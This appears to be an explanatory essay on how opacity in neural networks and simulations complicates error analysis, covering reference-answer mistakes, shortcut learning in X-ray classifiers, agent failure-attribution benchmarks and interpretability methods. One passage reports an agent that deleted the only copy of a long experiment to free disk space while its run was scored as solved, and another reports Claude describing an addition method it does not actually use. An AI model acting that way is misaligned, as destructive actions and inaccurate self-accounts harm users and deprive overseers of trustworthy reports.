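# How opacity in machine systems affects error analysis and the evaluation of novel correct outputs

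## What makes a machine's output opaque, and what counts as an error?

In the study of computing, a system is opaque when people cannot say why it gave a particular output, even with full access to it. Neural networks, which underlie chatbots and much of the software that reads medical images, are the usual example. An engineer can print out every number inside one and still be unable to explain a particular answer. Opacity differs from secrecy because publishing an opaque system leaves it about as opaque as before, whereas a bank that hides its credit formula could solve the problem by publishing it.

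Opacity makes it harder to analyse a system's errors and to recognise correct outputs that nobody expected. In error analysis, engineers sort wrong outputs by kind and trace them to causes they can repair. A correct answer that contradicts expert opinion and comes without reasons looks much like a mistake. Philosophers have argued for two decades about what "opaque" means. "Error" has received less scrutiny, although people often confuse its two meanings.

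### Opacity in computer simulations

The philosophical discussion began with simulations, programs that trace how a system such as the climate changes over time. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2008) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of its "epistemically relevant" elements at that time. These are roughly the steps that bear on whether the result is justified. The process is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes such knowledge impossible. A long proof may be opaque to a student at first, but the student can come to understand it by studying it. Nobody can do the same with a large simulation, because it runs too many steps too fast for any person or group to reproduce. Humphreys borrows an illustration from the physicist Steven Weinberg, in which a computer follows every molecule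 in a glass of water. It would produce a mountain of tape, and nobody would know how to find the turbulence or the temperature in it.

Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, found this definition hard to apply because it doesn't specify which elements are relevant. If an element is a large unit, such as the computed state of the whole model at one moment, a scientist can look at most of them, so the simulation is not opaque. If an element is a single addition, there are too many to know, but it is doubtful that each one is relevant.

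Beisbart also thinks that knowing the steps would not be enough. He imagines a scientist, Susan, who knows and has checked every relevant computation in a simulation. She may still not grasp which earlier steps made a later value high, and she may be unable to say what would have happened had one step gone differently. Beisbart therefore calls a method opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This definition is the better starting point for thinking about errors, because an engineer who wants to repair a fault has to know what change would have led to a different output, and Susan lacks that knowledge. The definition also makes opacity a matter of degree, so being unable to say why an output arose is a difficulty that research may reduce.

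### How a neural network reaches an answer

Even when a simulation is opaque, somebody wrote its equations. A review of Humphreys's 2004 book *Extending Ourselves* mentions another source of opacity, the lack of any explicit algorithm linking inputs to outputs. Neural networks are opaque in this way.

A network is a long chain of small calculations in layers, as Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, describe it. Each unit, or neuron, takes numbers $x_1, \dots, x_n$ from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds a constant $b$, and passes the sum through a simple threshold-like function $\sigma$:

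$$\text{output} = \sigma(w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

A neural network that reads scans takes in the brightness of every pixel as a number. Each layer transforms the numbers it receives using adjustable values called weights, and the last layer produces a score, say 0.91, which the software reports as "cancer". During training, a learning algorithm compares the network's outputs with labels that people have attached to example scans, and repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the average mismatch. Engineers then test the network on scans they held back from training, and put it to use if it does well enough. The finished program contains no explicit rule for treating growths with ragged edges as suspicious. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) explains that engineers design the rules of training but not the resulting behaviour.

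Models are opaque even to their developers. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) acknowledges that the company does not understand how its models do most of what they do. Researchers disagree about how far this can change. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire now thinks that networks are fairly orderly inside and that researchers have been misreading them. He gives the example of a neuron in an early image-recognition network that responded to both cars and cats. This seemed like a muddle until he concluded that the neuron was responding to a V shape common to both. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center replied that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

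### Opacity about predictions, training and updates

The question "Why did it answer that?" can be about the prediction, the training behind it, or a change since the last version.

Prediction opacity is the inability to say why a given input led to a given output. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, attributes it to size, because a diagnostic network may contain millions of weights and human short-term memory holds very few things at once.

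Training opacity is the difficulty of explaining how training produced a model's weights. Stein and Raidl, who call it learning opacity, compare training to the complex systems that natural scientists study. Small differences in the starting weights can grow into large ones, each adjustment affects the next, and the result depends on the particular training data and sometimes on the order of the examples. Because these features are basic to how networks learn, Stein and Raidl suspect that some of the opacity is irreducible. A model can be easy to read and still have training opacity. For example, anyone can read a model with two weights, but nobody may be able to reconstruct how ten thousand examples, in an unrecorded order, produced those weights.

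Hatherley coined the term "update opacity" for the inability to say why a new version of a system answers differently from the old one. Developers retrain medical software because patients, equipment and record-keeping change. A doctor might enter identical findings for two patients with matching histories, one before an update and one after, and receive two different diagnoses. An explanation of the current version does not help much, since the question is why the two versions differ. Hatherley also cites evidence that adding training data sometimes lowers accuracy, so the newer answer is not automatically the better one.

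The type of opacity that gets in the way depends on the repair being attempted. An engineer trying to explain why a system misread one scan faces prediction opacity, while an engineer deciding which training examples to remove faces training opacity. If a fault first appeared on a particular day, the engineer probably needs to compare versions of the system.

### Truth and the reference answer

An error is a departure from a standard, and evaluators use two standards. One is the truth, such as whether a patient has cancer. The other is the reference answer, which is whatever an evaluator scores the output against, such as a label, an answer key, a software test, a clinical measurement or an expert's verdict. Evaluators use the reference answer because they usually cannot check the truth directly.

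The substitution is easy to miss, even in the mathematics. The simplest scoring rule that Stein and Raidl give, the 0-1 loss, is

$$L = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } f(x) \neq y \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $f(x)$ is the network's output for input $x$ and $y$ is the label. Stein and Raidl call $y$ the "true label", but nothing in the formula makes it true. If a clerk attached the wrong biopsy result to a scan, a network that reads the scan correctly scores a 1, an error.

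Simulations have a similar ambiguity. Beisbart discusses a British climate model, HadCM3, in which the global average sea level rises by 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. That figure can be correct in the sense that the program solved the model's equations properly, even if the actual sea level rises by a different amount.

Since an output can be correct or wrong, and evaluators can count it as correct or wrong, there are four cases:

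| | Evaluators count it as correct | Evaluators count it as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The output is correct** | Correct acceptance | False rejection |
| **The output is wrong** | False acceptance | Correct rejection |

(These are not the "false positives" and "false negatives" of medical testing. A false positive is a system's mistake about a patient. A false rejection is an evaluator's mistake about a system.)

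In an invented example, a hospital tests a program on 1,000 scans, each of which shows cancer or does not. The program reads 950 correctly, the answer key is wrong for 40, and the two sorts of mistake are unrelated. About 38 of the correct readings will be marked as errors because the key is wrong. About 2 of the 50 wrong readings will also fall on scans with a wrong key and, with only two answers available, will match it by luck. The hospital records 86 errors, and 38 of them, or 44%, are false rejections. If the program improves until it misreads only 10 scans, while the key stays the same, the share rises to about 80%. So as the program improves, its recorded errors become a poorer guide to its actual faults. These figures depend on the assumption that the mistakes are unrelated. A program that learned from labels with the same faults as the key will tend to repeat them, which leads to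 more false acceptances, where a wrong reading matches the key and is not recorded as an error.

### A disagreement over a scan

Suppose a classifier, a program that sorts chest scans into "cancer" and "clear", outputs "cancer" for a scan that a radiologist has read as clear. The classifier gives no reasons. A review panel has to enter one answer in the record, and that becomes the reference answer.

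Suppose that the patient does have cancer and the panel agrees with the classifier. This is the best of the four cases, but nobody has learned what indicated the tumour, so the radiologist is no better able to recognise the next one. The panel also cannot rule out that the classifier used a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no proper bearing on the question, such as a mark that one hospital's scanner leaves on its images. A classifier that was right for that reason may well fail at the next hospital.

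If the panel sides with the radiologist instead, it makes a false rejection. A human colleague who disagreed could have pointed to a spot behind a rib and asked for a second look. The radiologist cannot question the classifier like this, and so has little idea how much its disagreement should lower their confidence in their own view. Hatherley, following earlier authors, calls this the reconciliation problem. The correct output is also recorded as an error, and engineers may retrain the classifier to avoid similar outputs.

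Now suppose that the patient is healthy. If the panel sides with the classifier, it makes a false acceptance and sends the patient for a needless biopsy. Reasons might have prevented this, because if the classifier had pointed to an old scar, the radiologist would have recognised it. If the panel sides with the radiologist, it gets the answer right and the engineers have a real error to work on, but they have no indication whether the scar, the scanner, a mislabelled training scan or the latest update caused it.

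### Novel correct outputs

In the case of false rejection, the panel may have overlooked a nodule that most radiologists would have spotted, and the classifier's output was then correct but ordinary. A novel correct output is one that is true or valid but was unknown to the experts of the time and therefore missing from their reference answers. The classifier's output would be novel if the only sign of cancer in the scan was a faint texture that no textbook yet connected with the disease, so that no radiologist at the time could have found it. Once textbooks include the texture, the same output is routine.

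Most false rejections come from a bad answer key and involve nothing novel. A typing slip can cause a false rejection, whereas a novel correct output requires something like a discovery. Some novel outputs can also be accepted at once, such as a new mathematical proof whose every step can be checked by software. An evaluator who suspects a discovery also has to rule out artefacts and strange errors. An artefact is a pattern produced by the instrument or model rather than by the thing being studied. In a strange error, a difference that people would miss or think irrelevant leads to an absurd answer.

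### Calibrated trust

The panel would do best with calibrated trust, which means relying on a system's outputs to the degree that they are correct, case by case. In Smithsonian Magazine's *How A.I. Will Reshape Radiology*, the radiologist Nina Kottler describes the ideal as a radiologist who accepts the AI's reading every time it is right and dismisses it every time it is wrong. Knowing a system's average accuracy is not enough for this, because a doctor who accepts every output of a classifier that is right nine times in ten also accepts all of its mistakes. Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs* says radiologists need both a sense of the system's overall reliability and the ability to spot its individual errors. Reasons for an output can help them tell correct outputs from errors. Experience can also help, since people who use a system for long enough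 learn where it tends to fail, although Hatherley points out that an update can make that experience out of date.

Some philosophers reply that a good track record is justification enough, and that doctors should follow their own judgment or the machine's, whichever is more reliable. Hatherley objects that this comparison often has no single answer. A classifier may beat doctors across the whole population but do worse among patients with a particular disease, and it is not obvious which comparison should apply to a given patient. He also answers the complaint that human experts are opaque too, arguing that they can at least respond to questions. That seems right, although people are sometimes mistaken about their own reasons. Track records can also be inaccurate because evaluators compile them by counting matches with reference answers, so false rejections make the system look less reliable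 than it is and false acceptances make it look more reliable.

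## Why is it hard to find the cause of an error in an opaque system?

When an ordinary program gives a wrong answer, a programmer can usually work backwards from the answer to the fault. Suppose a hospital's dose calculator multiplies a child's weight in kilograms by 5 to get a dose in milligrams. For a child who weighs 20 kg, the dose should be 100 mg, but the program prints 220. The programmer looks at the intermediate values, sees a weight of 44 instead of 20, and finds the line that reads the weight in pounds. Changing that line corrects the dose for every child without changing the rest of the program.

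Scientists can often trace an error in a simple equation-based model to one parameter and correct it there, as Rathkopf (2026) observes in *From Hallucination to Reliability*. For example, if a model of a parachute jump always predicts too early a landing, its value for air resistance is probably too low, and a physicist can measure air resistance separately.

Both repairs work because the parts of the system have known meanings. The programmer can tell that 44 is wrong only because that number is supposed to be the child's weight in kilograms.

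### Why the method fails for networks

A weight in a neural network has no such agreed meaning. Training sets its value, and nobody can look up what that value should have been. Rathkopf thinks it is unclear whether individual parameters represent anything, although researchers can use tools for inspecting models to attach meanings to some larger parts.

An engineer can calculate how much each weight influenced an output. That does not identify a culprit, because many different changes would correct the output. Take a model with only two weights:

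$$f(x_1, x_2) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$$

Suppose a model computes $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and its output for the input (1, 1) is too high by 1. Lowering $w_1$ by 1 corrects this, and so does lowering $w_2$ by 1, or lowering both by a half. All three repairs correct the error equally well, but they affect other inputs differently. For the input (1, 0), the first lowers the output by 1, the second leaves it unchanged, and the third lowers it by a half. If the output for (1, 0) was already correct, the first and third repairs make it wrong. More examples would help an engineer choose between repairs, but a large network has billions of weights, and most of them contribute to answers on many unrelated subjects.

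Errors can also be hard to trace in hand-written models if the models are large enough. In *Holism, Entrenchment, and the Future of Climate Model Pluralism* (2010), Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg concluded that scientists cannot attribute the successes and failures of a complex climate model to particular modules. A climate model has modules for the atmosphere, the oceans, sea ice and so on, often written by different groups. The modules exchange results continually while the simulation runs, and modellers adjust them until the whole model behaves realistically. An adjustment to the cloud calculations may therefore compensate for an error in the ocean module. Installing a more accurate ocean module may then make the forecast worse, even though the new module is not at fault.

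The difference in opacity between neural networks and equation-based models is partly one of degree. Climate scientists at least know what each module represents and can compare, for example, simulated clouds with real ones, but engineers have nothing similar to check a neural network's weights against.

### Does finding an error help to fix the model?

Rathkopf defines hallucinations as errors that come from the model itself, not from its training data or input. For example, AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of biological molecules, has produced detailed structures where none exist. Rathkopf thinks such errors are inevitable in any model that must go beyond its data. There are about $10^{130}$ possible sequences of 100 amino acids, the units that make up proteins, so no set of examples could determine what every output should be. Opacity also prevents engineers from tracing a hallucination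 to an operation they could correct. He concludes that there is "no direct pathway" from discovering an error to building a more reliable model.

Finding errors in an opaque system is useful even when their cause is unknown. Engineers often collect the scans that a network misclassified, label them correctly, and run the learning algorithm again. The algorithm adjusts all the weights together, so nobody has to know which ones were responsible. Hatherley describes retraining as one of the most commonly suggested remedies when a system's performance declines, and it often works.

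The claim is easier to defend if the emphasis is on "direct". A programmer who corrects the dose calculator knows why it will now give the right answer, while an engineer who retrains a network knows only that it did better on the scans in the latest test. Because added data sometimes lowers accuracy, the engineer also has to retest cases that the old version got right. And if some of the recorded errors were correct answers wrongly rejected, retraining teaches the network to give wrong answers.

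### Possible causes of one wrong answer

Retraining is more likely to work if the engineers know what kind of error occurred. Suppose a network reads a scan as clear and a biopsy then finds cancer. The biopsy could be wrong, in which case there is no error to explain. If the biopsy is right, the error has at least five possible causes, all of which produce the same output.

| Possible cause | What happened | What would support this explanation |
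|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | Clerks had labelled similar training scans "clear" by mistake | Radiologists re-read those scans and find tumours |
| Missing data | The training set contained few tumours of this kind | The network misses this kind far more often than others, and improves when engineers add examples |
| Shortcut | The network relied on a mark that is common on healthy patients' scans | Its answer changes when engineers erase the mark and leave the lungs alone |
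| Changed conditions | The hospital bought a new scanner after the network's training | Errors rise from that date, but the network still reads scans from the old machine well |
| Chance | The scan was a borderline case, and training happened to put it on the wrong side | Networks trained from different starting weights disagree about it |

Changed conditions are easy to overlook because the network stays the same, so an engineer who examined only its weights would find nothing new. In one of Hatherley's examples, a hospital replaces its record-keeping software, and the same information reaches the network in a different format. In another, a celebrity's diagnosis prompts many more people to seek help for a rare condition, and a network trained when few patients had it does worse.

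An error may also be due to chance. Stein and Raidl illustrate sensitivity to starting conditions with a ball placed on the peak of a roof, where a tiny difference decides which way it rolls. Similarly, small differences in how training starts may decide how a system classifies a borderline scan.

Some of these tests take a lot of computation because the engineers have to train the network again. The causes also overlap. A network may have learned a shortcut because its training data lacked examples in which the shortcut fails, and then the shortcut and the missing data both explain the error. *RGDT-Bench* (2026), a test of how well language models (the networks behind chatbots) apply rules and justify their decisions, found that faults in reasoning overlap too. Of 391 responses that left out a necessary condition, 385 also had another kind of fault, so a single label for each would have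 been misleading.

### Faults behind correct answers

All 391 of those responses had reached the correct decision. Error analysis starts from wrong outputs, so it misses faults that happen to produce correct ones. In an opaque system, such a fault can go unnoticed until conditions change.

The best-known example is *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018), by John Zech and colleagues. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Indiana University, and trained a network on scans from the first two. They then measured how often it gave a scan with pneumonia a higher score than a scan without, which guessing would do 50% of the time. The network did so about 93% of the time on new scans from Mount Sinai and the NIH, but only about 82% of the time on scans from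 Indiana.

About a third of the Mount Sinai scans showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH scans. A program that knew only where each scan came from could have scored 86% on the first of these tests. In a separate test, networks identified the source of more than 99.9% of the scans. To check whether the difference in pneumonia rates affected the scores, the researchers built some training sets in which pneumonia was equally common at both institutions and others in which it was ten times as common at one of them. Networks trained on the uneven sets scored higher on scans from Mount Sinai and the NIH, but not on scans from Indiana.

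Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee reported a starker case in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021). Early in the pandemic, researchers often took COVID scans from one collection and other scans from a different one, so anything that distinguished the collections also predicted the label. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on such data. On the same measure, the networks scored about 99% with new scans from the same collections and less than 80% with scans from other hospitals. The features that influenced the networks included lettering at the edge of the image and the position of the patient's shoulders.

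These networks are now history, and their scores are no guide to present-day medical AI. But the way the researchers found the faults is still instructive. Studying the errors on familiar scans would probably not have been enough, because the shortcuts worked on those scans. The researchers had to test the networks where the shortcuts stopped working. (An odd-looking feature is not always a shortcut, since some patterns that people cannot see may really indicate disease.)

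### Finding the step that went wrong

Much recent research on error analysis concerns agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser. Finding the step that caused a failure, which researchers call failure attribution, is easier than finding the weight at fault because an agent leaves a log that people can read.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, defined the step to look for. Let $Z$ be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Let $\tau$ be the original run, and let $\tau^{(t)}$ be the same run with the mistake at step $t$ corrected and the later steps adjusted to match. The mistake is decisive if

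$$Z(\tau) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad Z(\tau^{(t)}) = 0,$$

which means that correcting it would have turned failure into success. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest counts as the cause.

This is close to what the programmer did with the dose calculator, except that it depends on a run that never took place. Three experts spent about 84 hours identifying the decisive steps in 184 logs of failed runs from 127 systems of cooperating agents. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers. The researchers named the collection Who&When and asked language models to find the same steps. The best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases but the decisive step in only 14.2%. On the shorter logs, showing GPT-4o the whole log at once was less accurate than picking a step at random.

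Methods have improved a good deal since then. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found the exact step in 52.7% of the same logs by first mapping which steps used information from earlier ones. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) reran ten earlier methods under the same conditions. The best reached 44.6%, and the paper's own method reached 46.7%. The two papers used different models, so the gap between their results may not mean much.

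Accuracy is lower on longer runs. The Who&When logs average 22 steps, whereas the 1,140 failed runs in *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) average 156. The paper's best method found the exact step in 24.1% of them. In a similar test, *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) asked six large models to find the first mistake in real runs. The best scores were 26.8% for software engineering and 32.3% for operating a computer. Those models, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, are no longer the strongest available.

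Using a stronger model may not, by itself, make locating the cause of an error much more accurate. In *SIRCA*, Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested their method with five models and saw no clear relation between a model's general ability and its accuracy at locating causes. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) also reports no consistent benefit from size. In one family of models, the version with 1.5 billion parameters did worse on the shorter logs than the version with 0.5 billion.

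### Why the right step is hard to identify

An error can start, spread and become visible at different steps. Jiang and colleagues give an example in which an agent assumes at step 5 that a setting is 40, without checking. It uses 40 in a calculation at step 12 and presents a wrong result at step 20. The user then points out that the configured value is 42. The step that needs repair is step 5, where the agent made the assumption.

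Later steps can also look worse than the original mistake. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent clicked the wrong thing at step 12, landed on an irrelevant page, and spent later steps trying to recover. A method that scores each step separately tends to identify the failed recovery as the error. Rahman and colleagues found that a step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong. Even so, 84.1% of the failed runs they examined for this ended on a step that looked correct in itself.

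Some failures have no decisive step. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) looked for the earliest action that made success impossible and found that most failed runs contained no such action. In those runs, the agents had left out something the task required. Rahman and colleagues found no single turning point in about 43% of failed runs.

People often disagree about which step caused an error. When two annotators labelled the same run for Zhang, Feng and colleagues, they chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and 38.1% of the pairs of labels were more than 20 steps apart. Experts later settled the disagreements, but in some of the 76% of cases that the best method got "wrong", its answer may have been as defensible as the reference answer. Rahman and colleagues' annotators agreed more closely, at 0.73 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is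 perfect agreement, so the labels are less likely to explain the low scores on their runs.

Finding the cause of an error is much easier when every step has a known right answer. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) describes language models calculating MD5, a standard procedure that turns a file into a short code through 64 fixed operations. The researchers knew what each operation should produce, so they could locate every error precisely. One error recurred at the same place, where the model skipped from 40 to 48. The location does not explain why the network skips there, so the engineers would still face prediction opacity if they wanted to change the model itself.

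### Planted errors

Researchers can also insert an error themselves, so that they know what caused the failure. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a collection of 12,326 failed runs made by inserting one error into each of many successful runs and keeping those that then failed. Deng and colleagues' method found the exact step of the error in 80.3% of a sample of 300 runs, although runs in this collection are short, averaging 7.5 steps.

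Planted errors can leave traces, however. In *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), Xu and Gao examined 311 of these runs, all by an agent that plays text games. In 310 of them, the agent's written reasoning stopped at the planted error, so anyone could find the error by choosing the last step that contained reasoning. Models that Xu and Gao trained on the labels scored between 99.7% and 100%, while GPT-4.1, without that training, scored 58.8%. When the researchers added plausible reasoning after the error, the trained models lost between 31 and 99 percentage points, and GPT-4.1 lost about 4. The trained models, like the X-ray networks, had relied on a shortcut that was not apparent from their near-perfect scores.

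Faults can also go unnoticed in successful agent runs. In one run that Rahman and colleagues describe, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long experiment. The agent completed its task, and the automatic check recorded the run as solved. An engineer who reviewed only failed runs would have missed the deletion.

### From locating an error to repairing it

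Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether their method's answers lead to effective repairs. Deng and colleagues tested this for their own method by passing its diagnoses of failed runs to a program that turns lessons from past runs into written instructions for an agent. Accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than when the program worked without the diagnoses.

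Rahman and colleagues trained a small model on runs in which people had labelled the mistakes, then used it to choose the best of several attempts at each task. The success rate rose from 81.8% to 90.2% on Terminal-Bench, a test of computer use, and from 75.6% to 78.0% on SWE-bench, a test of software repair.

Neither gain required finding a faulty weight in the agent. This fits Rathkopf's proposal that scientists should judge the reliability of the whole procedure around a model, including the checks that filter its outputs. But choosing among attempts cannot help when every attempt is wrong.

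## What can be learned by looking inside the system?

Engineers can make an agent more reliable without knowing why its network gave a particular answer. To find out why, researchers trace the answer back to parts of the input or to intermediate calculations, or read the reasons the model writes down. All three approaches have explained some outputs well, but they have also produced convincing explanations that were wrong, so researchers have had to find ways to test the explanations too.

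### Maps of the inputs that mattered

A saliency map highlights the parts of an input that most influenced the output. Suppose a network has given a scan a high score for cancer. For each pixel $x_i$, the simplest method calculates how much the score $f$ would change if that pixel alone became slightly brighter, which is the gradient $\partial f / \partial x_i$. It then colours the pixels with the largest effect.

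Adebayo and colleagues (2018) argued in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that an explanation should change when a model's weights change. Their example was a model that computes $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, whose gradients with respect to the inputs are $w_1$ and $w_2$. A network's weights hold everything it has learned, so a saliency map that hardly depends on them cannot help anyone find a fault in what it learned.

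Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, all at once or a layer at a time, and compared the saliency maps before and after. They also trained networks on images with random labels. Only two of the methods they tried fully passed these tests, according to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023). Given a handwritten zero, most methods drew much the same map for a network trained on random labels as for one trained on correct labels. An engineer who saw a tumour outlined on such a map might conclude that the network had recognised it, when the method would have outlined the tumour whether or not the network had.

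Later studies reported more favourable results for saliency maps. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) compared eight methods and found that those that leave the gradients unmodified do respond to randomised weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) identified a problem with the test. If an image contains only one object, that object may dominate the map whatever the network has learned. The researchers therefore put two objects in each image and trained different networks to identify different ones. The maps now highlighted the object that determined the label, and they looked different from the maps of a random network. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the original test, was among the methods that passed this version.

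Even an accurate saliency map shows only which parts of an image the network was sensitive to. It might highlight a tumour without showing whether the network responded to its ragged edge, its brightness or its position. Sometimes the location is enough to identify a problem. Maps helped to reveal that COVID detectors were using lettering at the edge of X-rays, which is a bad basis for a diagnosis regardless of which features of the lettering the network used.

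### Tracing a circuit

Researchers use circuit tracing to try to recover the steps between input and output. Anthropic (2025) describes it as a search first for features, which are building blocks that people can interpret, and then for the circuits through which those features interact.

To find the features, researchers train a second network to imitate the layers of the first. The second network has far more units, but training keeps most of them inactive at any moment, which tends to make each one more specialized. Researchers label each of these features by looking at the texts that activate it. They then run the model on one prompt, calculate how strongly each active feature affects later features and the output, and discard the weak connections. The result is a diagram of how the model may have produced that answer.

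The last step is an experiment. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, researchers asked the model Claude for the capital of the state where Dallas is located. The diagram suggested that Claude first activated features for Texas and then used them to reach "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the answer changed to "Sacramento". This resembles the test for a decisive mistake in an agent's log, except that the researchers changed a step inside the model.

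#### How Claude added two numbers

Anthropic also traced how Claude added 36 and 59, and found two routes operating at the same time. One estimated the total, and the other worked out the last digit from the 6 and the 9. If the total is between 88 and 97 and ends in 5, it must be 95.

When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens. Claude presumably learned to explain addition from texts that people wrote, while training separately produced the method it uses to add.

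The difference would matter if Claude got a sum wrong. If it answered 85, an engineer who believed its description would look for a forgotten carry, but the traced circuit has no carrying step. The trace suggests that the error came from the route that estimates the size of the total, since the last digit is right. If the answer were 94, the digit route would be the first place to check.

#### Why Claude invented facts

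The same research identified a cause of some hallucinations. Claude had a circuit, active by default, that led it to say it could not answer. When a question mentioned a well-known person, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for familiar names suppressed this circuit and Claude answered. When the question used the made-up name Michael Batkin, the circuit stayed active and Claude declined.

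When the researchers then artificially activated the "known answer" features while asking about Batkin, Claude fairly consistently replied that he played chess. Anthropic concluded that natural hallucinations can happen in the same way, when a name is familiar enough to suppress the refusal but the model knows little else about the person. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a longer account of the research, describes a likely case in which Claude was asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and named a famous one that he did not write.

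This finding is a partial exception to Rathkopf's view that engineers cannot trace hallucinations to particular operations, because the researchers found an operation and produced the predicted error by changing it. Repairing the model is harder, because weakening the familiar-name signal everywhere would probably make it refuse many questions it can answer correctly. Engineers would still have to work out when the signal should be strong.

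#### How far to trust a trace

These are some of the method's best results. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and Anthropic said in 2025 that a person needed several hours to understand the circuits for even a short prompt. The diagrams also describe a second network that imitates the original imperfectly.

The labels on features can also mislead. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) includes early evidence that features with similar descriptions can have different effects on a model's behaviour. A feature labelled "Texas" because it is active in texts about Texas may do little to make the model talk about Texas. To find out, an engineer would have to alter the feature or look at its connections to later parts of the network.

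*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns more generally that saliency maps, learned features and even experiments on a network's parts can yield plausible explanations of neural networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis of the time found places in the salmon's brain that appeared to respond to human emotions. The scientists had tested a great many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some matched by chance. The 2025 paper recommends treating each explanation of a network as a statistical estimate with some uncertainty, and testing it against definite alternatives. The changed answer in the Dallas experiment is stronger evidence than a sensible-looking diagram because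 it tested a specific prediction that could have failed.

### Are single neurons readable after all?

Researchers turned to learned features because individual neurons seemed too hard to interpret. Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron was not a natural unit for human understanding, since many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated things. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., January 2026) has weakened that view by finding that researchers can trace circuits through the original neurons with about as few parts as through learned features.

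Cammarata went further in October in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. A neuron's output can be positive or negative, and he counts the two directions separately. He estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, roughly 90% of these directions have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He thinks many neurons appear muddled because their jobs spread to neighbouring cases during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

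A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested whether neurons could be described well enough to predict when they respond. AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron, and a second model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would respond to a passage. The second model was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. That comparison is fairly easy, because most random passages contain little that would activate a neuron that responds to "Colorado". The Colorado neuron also had a rare second use, responding to "tornado". A high average score can hide such rare uses, which an engineer may need to know about when a model makes a strange error.

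*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examined what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron was active for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and the other about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it was adding "John", since the tool is called John the Ripper. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

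To read these contributions, Shone and Dunlap used a technique called the J-lens, which Anthropic's researchers had introduced earlier in 2026. The J-lens translates a model's internal activity into words that the model has not written. Hugging Face's *J-Space* explains a simpler relative, the logit lens, which takes the numbers $h_l$ at layer $l$ and passes them straight to the model's final step:

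$$\text{LogitLens}(h_l) = W_U\,\text{norm}(h_l)$$

Here "norm" rescales the numbers, and $W_U$ converts them into a score for each possible next word. The highest-scoring word is roughly the one the model would produce if the remaining layers did nothing. The question "What is the number of legs on the animal that spins webs?" doesn't contain the word "spider". If "spider" scores highly in a middle layer, that suggests the model identified the animal before it retrieved the number of legs.

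If neurons are readable, engineers can analyze a network's errors by studying it directly, which avoids the errors that an imitation introduces. But a repair like the one to the dose calculator also requires knowing what a value should have been. An engineer can know that a neuron adds "John" without knowing how strongly it should do so in a given sentence.

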